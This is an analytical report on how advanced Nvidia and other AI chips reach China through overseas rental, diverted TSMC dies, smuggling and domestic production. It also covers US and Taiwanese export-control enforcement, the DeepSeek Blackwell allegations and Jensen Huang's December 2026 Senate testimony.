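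Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken its laws. It added that Malaysian law did not class AI servers as controlled goods and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. If the data centre's owner had obtained its chips honestly, nothing in the published account shows that the engineers broke the American rules of the time.

Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asia. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that they use the H20 there, which is puzzling because Nvidia made that chip for the Chinese market and a tenant abroad could lawfully rent a better one. ByteDance seems to rent the most. SemiAnalysis has described it as the largest customer of Oracle, the American cloud company. Forecasts from early 2026 put the largest cluster ByteDance and Oracle share in Southeast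 Asia at about 250,000 B300-equivalents by that summer. Even on a cautious conversion, that is more than 600,000 H100e, so this one cluster could rival all the smuggled hardware in China.

A cloud company abroad could offer Chinese firms thousands of linked chips with Nvidia's support, which no Shenzhen dealer could. Price probably doesn't explain the appeal of renting abroad. The Institute for Progress puts the median on-demand rate for an H200 at about $4 an hour in late 2025, or about $23,000 a month for eight. In April 2026, Chinese firms were paying up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,000) a month to rent a newer B300 server in China.

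The total amount of computing power that Chinese firms rent from American cloud providers is unknown, and the providers do not publish a count, if they keep one. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post, gives rough bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022, and the upper bound seems to be roughly what they would have left after serving American AI labs. It is therefore a limit on what they could rent to China, and little can be inferred from it about what they do rent.

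ChinaTalk's figure of about one million is more useful, though its estimate of China's total computing power ranges widely, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, largely for this reason. A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies also suggests that the business is large. Jefferies expects the November rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Those rules also cover ordinary sales to five countries, so only part of the sum concerns Chinese tenants. Kress expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

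### How TSMC came to make Huawei's chips

Some of the hardware counted as Chinese in statistics came from Taiwan. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die (a single piece of processed silicon) inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, when the United States extended its export controls to foreign-made chips for Huawei.

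TSMC halted deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-machine maker Bitmain, after a chip it had been making for Sophgo turned out to match the one in Huawei's processor. TSMC also informed the American and Taiwanese authorities. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

Chip factories work from the customer's design files, so TSMC knew exactly what it was making, but it relied on Sophgo to say who the chips were for. The design should still have prompted questions, because few products other than data-centre processors need such a large die made with an advanced process. Epoch AI puts each die in the Ascend 910C, the next model, at about 665 square millimetres, while the largest die that current equipment can print is about 850.

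In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that more than two million dies had reached Huawei this way. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million. An Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these would make 1 million to 1.5 million processors, minus any lost in assembly. Epoch's production figures imply that each 910C has the computing power of about 0.8 H100e, so the dies could supply 800,000 to 1.2 million H100e. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled Nvidia hardware and several hundred times the computing power of the 74 servers in the Keelung case.

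If Sophgo was buying for Huawei, its purchases were by far the largest known diversion from Taiwan, though they involved no Nvidia chips, false customs forms or repacked crates. They do not add to the smuggled total, because the estimates include the processors in Huawei's own production.

In response, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. That month it also issued the due-diligence rule that contains the current performance thresholds, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS trusts the designer or someone reliable vouches for the finished product. The November 2026 rule removed two ways to overcome that presumption for designers in China and several other countries (National Law Review, 2026). Reuters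 reported in April 2025 that a US investigation of TSMC could lead to a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC said it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

Taiwan added Huawei and its main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese firms need a permit to export to them. This rule would not have blocked Sophgo's orders, because Sophgo was not on any list when it placed them.

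### What China makes itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce about 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore have just under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

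Chinese hardware lags furthest behind in the chips themselves. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022. SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and its less mature process makes a large die more likely to contain a defect. Epoch thinks this defect risk is why Huawei cut each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres when it began to rely on SMIC for the Ascend 950.

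A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits the number of AI chips Chinese firms can make. This memory is hard to make because manufacturers have to stack thin dies and connect them with thousands of tiny wires. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces little of it so far. To work around the shortage, Huawei is building about half of this year's chips with slower, more plentiful memory.

| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | Chips | Source of the memory |
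|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stock and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, and a 910C has about 80%. By that measure, more than 40% of the computing power Huawei produces in the year depends on foreign memory. Epoch expects the old stock of this memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

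David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which forecasts that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States this year. The estimate is lower partly because it compares Huawei's output with all American chips, including Google's and Amazon's.

Huawei and other Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million AI cards in 2025, of which about 812,000 were Huawei's, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million in China. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China. These findings can both be true because Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about five times the computing power of Nvidia's H20.

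Chinese developers want more chips than this supply can provide. In a leaked transcript, which the AI company DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that he had asked for 200,000 Huawei chips and was allocated 16,000. He put Huawei's capacity for the year at about 750,000, half of Epoch's figure. His number matches the figure for the 950PR alone, so he may have meant only that model. DeepSeek had also tried repeatedly and failed to train a model on Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips for inference.

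### The sources side by side

The estimates below come from different analysts and dates, and the first and fourth rows are ChinaTalk's.

| Source | H100e | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign chips, before the H200 | About 460,000 | End of 2025 |
| Licensed H200s on the mainland | Tens of thousands, at most about 90,000 | November 2026 |
| Chips rented abroad | About 1 million (670,000 to 9 million) | 2026 |
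| Chinese-made chips, some with TSMC dies | 904,000 | End of 2025 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Forecast for the year |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | End of 2025 |

Smuggling probably supplies less computing power than either domestic production or renting, though its estimated range overlaps with both. It has mattered more than its size suggests for the newest hardware, because Huawei makes nothing comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies cannot lawfully import those chips, though they could rent them before November 2026.

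Beijing could increase Chinese firms' computing power faster than smugglers can by letting in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, which would add about as much as Huawei is likely to produce in eight months. Even so, ChinaTalk's total for China, including smuggled and rented chips, is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, a little over half of what Epoch estimates Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

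## Why does diversion concern US policymakers?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supply about 3% of the world's AI computing power, far too little for China to match the United States. American officials and legislators worry more about who gets the chips. A few dozen can serve a military laboratory, and a few thousand can train a leading AI model. Some also fear that Washington will lose bargaining power over Beijing if smugglers keep breaking US export rules.

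### Purchases by institutions with defence ties

Most public evidence of military use comes from purchase notices that Chinese universities and institutes post online. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in such records, enough to fill only seven servers. According to its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a state institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s for a communications platform, and Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s (A100s that Nvidia modified for the Chinese market) to help control a container terminal remotely. The university has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer.

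Those stated purposes are civilian, and the defence ties are often loose. C4ADS calls Peking University's links to the defence industry "indirect". A university's defence ties do not show that a particular chip is used for defence work.

The connection is closer at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 its management school bought two H200s from a little-known Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters report on Cybernews. Per chip, that is more than twice the reported price for licensed buyers. In January its cybersecurity school had spent almost the same sum to rent two servers, with 16 H200s in total, for seven months.

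Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese records from 2026 and describes outright purchases of just 20 chips in total. NDTV's *Explained* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *Despite sanctions, Chinese military, universities, and government bodies procure Nvidia GPUs* summarise two older Reuters reviews that found similar cases. The table shows the buyers with the clearest defence ties.

| Institution | Hardware | Date | Stated use |
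|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Six A100s | May 2023 | Training a language model |
| PLA Air Force Medical University | Eight H200s (sought) | August 2025 | Medical AI and biosurveillance |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Sixteen H200s (rented) | January 2026 | Fine-tuning AI models and reinforcement learning |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | At least 24 A100s (rented) | April 2026 | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations |
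| Beihang University | Four A800s | April 2026 | Not reported |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Two H200s | October 2026 | Not reported |

The simulation contract looks most like weapons research because engineers use such calculations to design aircraft, though they also use them for cars and turbines. The records contain little information about where the chips came from. Licensed H200s started to reach mainland China in August 2026, so chips at Northwestern Polytechnical could have come from a lawful importer as easily as from a smuggler.

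### The satellite company and its sixteen chips

Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which operates the Jilin-1 imaging satellites, trained a family of image-analysis models on 16 Nvidia A800s for 150 days, according to *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The company trained the models on 15 million satellite images and tested them on tasks such as recognising objects and detecting changes between images. The paper lists national security surveillance among the satellites' uses, along with farming and city planning.

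The company's customers give US policymakers a practical reason for concern. The United States sanctioned it in 2023 for supplying images to Russia's Wagner Group, and again in May 2026 for providing images of American bases to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. NDTV Profit's *How Nvidia Chips Ended Up Helping A Satellite Iran Used*, a summary of a CNBC investigation, reports that the Guard acquired a Jilin-1 satellite in September 2024 and used it in March 2026 to photograph bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan before and after Iranian strikes.

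The case does not show that diverted chips helped Iran. CNBC did not establish that the satellite used the AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, and the model runs on computers on the ground. No one outside the company seems to know when it bought the chips. The training images date from 2023, so the company probably could not have started training on the full set before 2024. But Nvidia could lawfully sell A800s to commercial, though not military, customers in China until late 2023. Nvidia says it stopped selling the chip that year and followed the rules. Huang told senators he would look into the report, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

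The small scale of the project is a problem for export controls even if Chang Guang bought the chips lawfully, because no control on a product sold in millions can reliably keep so few chips from a determined buyer. The project's sixteen A800s have about the computing power of five H100s. Judging by peak speed, a single B300 server could do the same work in four to six weeks. About seven of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors would also match the A800s, if the company could get its software to run on them.

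The military-linked purchases and rentals described here come to fewer than 300 chips, less than 0.1% of the 466,000 that Epoch estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. This probably understates military use. The armed forces have good reason not to publish sensitive purchases, and C4ADS found restricted chips hidden in large orders for many products. A Chinese company could also do military work on chips it bought for its own business. Liberal.gr's *Γερουσιαστές των ΗΠΑ προειδοποιούν τον CEO της Nvidia για το επικείμενο ταξίδι*, a Greek news report, says a senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the AI developer DeepSeek was supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies to get around the controls. The official's statement is the only basis for that claim.

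Nvidia has argued that the Chinese military is unlikely to depend on American technology. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang defended this position before the Senate. The argument is plausible for weapons in service, because no army wants a supplier that an adversary can cut off. It is less convincing for research, where an engineer can train a model on Nvidia chips and later run it on Chinese ones.

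### What Chinese AI developers gain

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official believed the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the company would remove technical traces of them before releasing the model. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

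DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, and the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of politicising trade.

Technical evidence followed in November. Before training a model, developers fill it with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the generating GPU has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the starting values. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue looked for these traces in published models and found that six, from four Chinese developers, matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same developers matched the older Hopper generation.

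Such a search can produce false matches because it tries about six trillion combinations. DePue calculates that the strongest match produced by chance should reach about eight standard deviations. The strongest evidence for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

DePue used the size of the model and the amount of training data to estimate how many chips each training run needed. The last column converts these figures at Epoch's rate of 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip.

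| Model | Developer | Blackwell chips, best estimate | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 1,000–1,500 | 2,500–3,750 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2,000–2,500 | 5,000–6,250 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,000–3,000 | 5,000–7,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 500–600 | 1,250–1,500 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 1,100–1,650 | 2,750–4,125 |

The table leaves out the sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, because it may be a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

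These findings support the official's claim about which chips DeepSeek used, assuming it trained the models on the same hardware that generated the starting values. They do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke US rules. Chinese companies could generally rent Blackwell chips abroad until November 2026, and these runs were small enough for one foreign data centre. If the official is right about Inner Mongolia, DeepSeek's chips almost certainly reached China unlawfully. For the other three developers, renting is at least as likely as smuggling.

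DePue also found that the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Tencent and three other developers still matched Hopper, the Nvidia chip generation that includes both the H800, which they could buy lawfully in 2023, and the banned H100.

The best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, or about 2% of the chips Epoch thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. These estimates cover only the final training runs. Developers also need chips for earlier experiments and for serving users afterwards.

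Advanced chips mostly save a developer time. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Training V4-Pro on that older cluster would have taken roughly five to nine months, compared with two to three months on Blackwells. Matching the Blackwells would have required 10,000 to 12,500 of Huawei's newest chips, most of the 16,000 that Huawei had reportedly allocated to DeepSeek.

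Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, concluded from the DeepSeek allegation that China has a "massive shortfall" of domestic AI chips, which licensed H200s would relieve. But Chinese developers get more than computing power from American companies. The same US official said that DeepSeek had probably relied on distillation (training a model with the help of a stronger one), which tighter customs checks would not stop.

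### How leaks weaken the controls

Export controls give Washington bargaining power only while Chinese firms have no other good source of the chips. If they can buy smuggled B300s, a licence for the weaker H200 is worth less to them, and a threat to withdraw it is less effective. Diversion also hurts sellers who obey the rules, because a distributor who refuses a suspicious order may lose it to a competitor who asks no questions. Foreign governments have less reason to spend money on policing re-exports if they think the goods will get through anyway.

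Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the DeepSeek allegation also undermines the case for lawful sales. He argued that if leading Chinese companies break the ban on Blackwells, Washington cannot expect them to keep a promise not to use licensed chips for the military. The two H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical would support his argument if they came from a licensed importer, but nobody has established that they did.

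In December 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticised President Trump for approving H200 sales to China on the day that the Justice Department announced a crackdown on people smuggling the same chip. A White House spokesman rejected the comparison, saying that smugglers supply unknown buyers without oversight, while licensed exports go to designated users after security checks, according to Alper, in *Senator calls for Nvidia CEO to testify on Trump approval*. The distinction is reasonable if the checks work. But prosecutors may find it harder to explain to a jury why sending an H200 to China in 2024 was a serious crime when the government now licenses the same sale.

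The administration has also held back from enforcement for diplomatic reasons. In June 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the White House had refrained from putting DeepSeek on the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with Beijing before Trump met Xi Jinping. If officials believed their own allegations, other Chinese companies learned from this that a summit could protect them. Holding back also gives Washington leverage, because it can still threaten to list DeepSeek.

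Unclear rules do similar damage. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials worried a gap in the regulations had let Chinese firms buy Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries, and that they issued new guidance to close it. A seller who shipped to such a subsidiary before the guidance could argue that the sale had looked lawful.

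But export controls can work even if some chips get through. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, said in early 2024 that stopping every chip was impractical because chips are small and easy to smuggle. He described the aim as making it difficult for China to build large clusters. Chinese buyers pay a premium for smuggled servers, which suggests that the controls do impose a cost.

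Beijing's own decision to keep about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong has limited American leverage more than smuggling has, though the smuggled supply may have made that decision a little easier.

### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

The Senate Banking Committee raised these concerns when it questioned Jensen Huang for more than three hours on 3 December 2026. Huang said that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips, which WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

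Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Huang whether chips were being diverted when he said there was no evidence of it. Huang answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. That answer covered only one customer, while his earlier statement had covered all of them. By November 2025 Singapore had charged three men over servers from Dell and Super Micro, US prosecutors had charged the owners of ALX Solutions, and Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed. None of these cases had been proved in court, but together they make it hard to defend a statement that there was no evidence of diversion.

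Huang's written statement was more careful. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them. US rules also cover sellers who had reason to know, so investigators will want to find out what Nvidia's staff could have noticed, which Huang's statement about his beliefs does not establish. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified separately to two House committees the day before, and members said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had controls suited to "a video game chip making company".

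Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, focused on whether companies like Nvidia can be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", and he counted remote access among the problems. He also demanded that Nvidia keep all its records on the matter (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

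Warren wanted to know why the government had allowed it. She accused Huang of lying to the public and investors, and perhaps to regulators, to justify sales to China, and said that prosecutors should charge him if he had committed crimes. Scott and Warren agreed that diversion was dangerous, but Warren also objected to sales that the Trump administration had licensed. Trump defended Huang on social media during the hearing and said that Congress should end its inquiry if it found nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’*.

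Three days later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of another interview that day, he said the department had charged 17 people over about a year and a half. He described Nvidia as the victim of other companies' lies, including made-up photographs of servers.

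His statement falls short of an exoneration. The department had not formally investigated Huang before his reinstatement as chief executive in November, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Officials relied on their inquiries into Super Micro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was not a target and had supplied documents and interviews. Those inquiries could well have turned up signs of complicity at Nvidia, so finding none is some evidence against it, but they were not designed to determine what Nvidia's managers knew.

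Blanche said he would charge anyone at Nvidia, whatever their rank, if evidence emerged against them. According to *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026), the company has delayed its quarterly report while it looks into whether Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive led to any violation of US law. The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas, some in recent weeks.

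### Does diversion matter as much as Washington thinks?

Nvidia is probably right that the largest smuggled data centres work poorly, but its argument is less persuasive for clusters of one or two thousand chips. If DeepSeek did train its models on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, a cluster of that size worked without official support. Independent shops already repair older Nvidia hardware, and Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay $1 million for a server they expected to fail. Official support matters even less to an institute that needs only sixteen chips.

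Nvidia also has a commercial reason to play down the harm. Diversion happens after the sale, so Nvidia receives its normal price for a diverted chip. But it has also lost customers and a good deal of trust in Congress because of the scandal.

Huang and David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser when the DeepSeek allegation appeared, argue that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. An Nvidia spokesperson said in July 2025 that "America wins" when the company's technology becomes the global standard. There is some evidence that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after trying Huawei's chips for training, and four Chinese developers seem to have moved to Blackwell as soon as they could get it.

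However, this argument supports licensed sales and does little to excuse diversion. Smuggled chips also keep Chinese programmers working with Nvidia's software, but Washington has no list of their users and no supply it can cut off. Beijing can also refuse to become dependent, as it did when it told companies to cancel orders and held up H200 imports.

The other half of the argument is that restrictions push China to build its own chips faster. The controls surely helped Huawei overtake Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, by removing its strongest competitor from much of the market. But China's ambition came before the controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips.

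Stopping the smugglers would send some of their customers to Huawei, which already cannot make enough chips to fill its orders. In the short term, this would mostly lengthen Huawei's backlog. Over several years, the extra revenue could pay for more factories, so Huang and Sacks may eventually be right. Any such gain for Huawei would be hard to separate from the effects of Beijing's subsidies and limits on Nvidia imports.

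## What does Taiwanese law punish, and how is it changing?

Breaking American export rules was not in itself a crime in Taiwan when the Keelung servers allegedly left for China, so prosecutors charged eight men with breach of trust and forgery instead.

Under Article 342 of the *Criminal Code of the Republic of China* (2022), breach of trust carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must show that someone managing another's affairs breached their duty, meant to gain unlawfully or do harm, and caused a loss. An outsider can be guilty only if they acted with someone who had such a duty. The loss may be the hardest part to prove in the Keelung case, because Nvidia and Super Micro made their sales, and the indictment relies on damage to their reputations, share prices and deliveries.

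Forging a private document also carries up to five years in prison, but making a false entry in one's own business papers carries at most three. Flying Tiger's end-user statement, which its president signed in his own company's name, seems closer to the second offence.

A trader who openly bought a server and flew it to Shenzhen without lying to anyone would have committed neither offence. Bloomberg's *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that officials warn such sellers that they may be breaking American rules, but can prosecute them only under other local laws.

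### A short list for China

Taiwan has had export controls for decades. Article 13 of the *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) forbids exporting "strategic high-tech goods" without permission and requires exporters to declare the end use and end user truthfully. The Ministry of Economic Affairs decides which goods count, and its International Trade Administration issues the permits.

The punishment depends on the destination. Article 27 makes it a crime to send listed goods to a "restricted region" without a permit, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million (a little over $90,000). For any other destination, Article 27-2 provides only for an administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a suspension of trading for up to a year, or the loss of the exporter's registration.

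Taiwan treats China as a restricted region for only 12 kinds of chipmaking machine, including lithography, etching and deposition equipment, while it controls more than 10,000 items for other restricted regions, according to the Central News Agency. The list for China follows a proposal, described in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012), to end China's restricted status except for those machines.

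Chips were left off the list deliberately. William Liu, head of the International Trade Administration, told legislators in June 2026 that the 12 items were chosen to protect Taiwan's industrial advantage, UDN reports. Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), added that Taiwanese companies used to send chips to China for assembly into products for the American market. They wanted to keep that business without helping China make its own advanced wafers. The list suited that purpose, but it left a server worth half a million dollars less strictly controlled than a machine for cleaning wafers.

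The law professor Lin Ching-fu pointed out at a legislative hearing on 2 November that the ministry's general list does not contain category 3A090, the American entry for advanced AI chips, according to UDN. It is therefore unclear why customs officers demanded a permit for the last 56 Keelung servers. They may have relied on another category or on the "catch-all" control, which Taiwan introduced in 2004 to strengthen checks on end uses and end users, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. Either basis depends more on an officer's judgement than an explicit entry for AI servers would.

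Taiwan also restricts sales to buyers on its entity list, which had more than 11,660 organisations and people on it by November 2026, according to UDN. Law.asia's *A tougher regulatory framework* explains that the authorities treat any transaction with a listed buyer as a potential military risk, whatever the goods. Huawei and SMIC have been on the list since June 2025. But the list works only if a listed name appears in the paperwork, and none appeared in Sophgo's orders or would appear in those of a front company in Jakarta or Tokyo.

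### The October 2026 plan

On 12 October 2026 the economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled goods, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Unlicensed shipments to China would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. Kung gave no starting date.

The plan had not taken effect by 6 December, when the ministry said it was still studying the measures and discussing them with companies, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. In September Kung had said that his ministry was largely ready but that the pace depended on the national security authorities, who were coordinating several departments, UDN reports.

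The ministry can act without a new law, since Article 13 lets it announce the goods and the regions they may not go to. UDN reports that the ministry prefers this route and intends to deal with advanced chips and computing first and machine tools later. DPP legislators have proposed a tougher amendment that would also cover materials, components and chipmaking equipment. The table compares the proposals, using the Act and UDN's summary of the bill.

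| Export without a permit | Law in early December 2026 | Kung's plan | DPP legislators' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server sent straight to China | Not a crime in itself | Up to 5 years, fine up to NT$3 million | Up to 10 years, fine of NT$5–10 million |
| AI server sent to China through a third country | Not a crime in itself | Probably the same, if the exporter knew | The same, in express terms |
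| AI server sent to Malaysia to stay there | Fine, if it needs a permit at all | Fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million | No new penalty |

The five-year maximum in Kung's plan is no higher than the sentence prosecutors already want for four of the Keelung defendants. The plan's main benefit would be to make cases easier to prove. Prosecutors would have to show that the exporter knowingly sent a listed product to China without a permit, but would no longer have to present Nvidia as a victim. The change could not affect the Keelung trial, because Taiwan does not punish people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them.

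The NT$3 million fine is too small to matter to a large smuggler. It is about a third of the profit that prosecutors allege on one Keelung server. Even the bill's maximum of NT$10 million would be about 0.01% of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent at Super Micro. Lin proposed tying fines to the value of the goods. The bill also provides for prison and confiscation of the proceeds, which are more serious threats.

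### What the plan might exempt

The ministry has not published a draft, so the exact exemptions are unknown. A person familiar with the trade talks told Bloomberg in June that Taiwan would probably control chips above a certain processing power, as the United States does. Liu Meng-chun, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, expects the list to cover advanced chips, about a quarter of all types, and to leave out older ones that China already makes.

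Orders already in progress could also be exempt from new controls. Article 8 of Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Enforcement Rules of the Foreign Trade Act* (2023) lets an exporter ship after a control takes effect if it holds a valid permit, or if it can prove it has already received payment or a foreign letter of credit. The documents must name the goods and quantities. The rule protects honest businesses from sudden changes, but Chinese buyers of restricted servers often pay in advance, so it could cover their orders too.

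The usual procedure would give them time to do so. When the ministry last added 18 items, including quantum computers and semiconductor equipment, it first published a draft and allowed 60 days for comment, according to 聯合新聞網's *經濟部預告：先進半導體設備等18項列入高科技貨品出口管制清單*. If it does the same for AI servers, traders will have two months to collect payment. The ministry could prevent this by setting an earlier cut-off date for prepaid orders, because Article 8 applies only where no other regulation sets a different rule. American law would still forbid the shipments.

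A company can still export a listed product if the ministry grants it a permit. A Taiwanese permit would probably be a formality for an H200 that Washington had licensed for a Chinese buyer, but such chips now have to go through the United States first anyway.

### The trade agreement with Washington

Kung attributed the plan to commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the representative offices of Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026. The United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwan promised investment and closer cooperation on security, including export controls.

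The ministry's November statement described four export-control commitments. Taiwan will keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing products from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It will enforce its rules with administrative and criminal penalties. It will control goods for national security reasons as well as for the older aim of preventing weapons proliferation, and extend the controls to intangible technology. Finally, it will align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule, a commitment that Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) also highlights.

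That last commitment could change more than the new list does. Taiwan's law mainly controls goods leaving its ports, whereas the American rule covers certain foreign-made goods as they move between countries. If Taiwan copied that rule in full, its law would also cover a Taiwanese-made server that a Malaysian company resells to China. The ministry has not said whether it intends to go that far, and it would have difficulty investigating in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's help.

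The agreement takes effect the day after both sides confirm in writing that they have finished their internal procedures (Ringel and Crosswy 2026, *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia*). In Taiwan it needs the approval of parliament (WTO Center, *US, Taiwan finalise deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods*), where the opposition parties together outnumber the DPP. They can delay the agreement or block the DPP legislators' bill. They have less influence over a ministry notice, because Article 13 does not require a vote, and this is probably one reason the ministry prefers a notice.

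### Beijing and the companies

Beijing objected to Taiwan's reported plan to tighten AI chip exports before the plan was published. In June 2026 Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused the DPP of pushing for economic decoupling and said that criminal penalties would damage Taiwan's own chip industry, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). In November another spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, said the proposed controls would obstruct normal business, according to 蔺's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow US* (2026).

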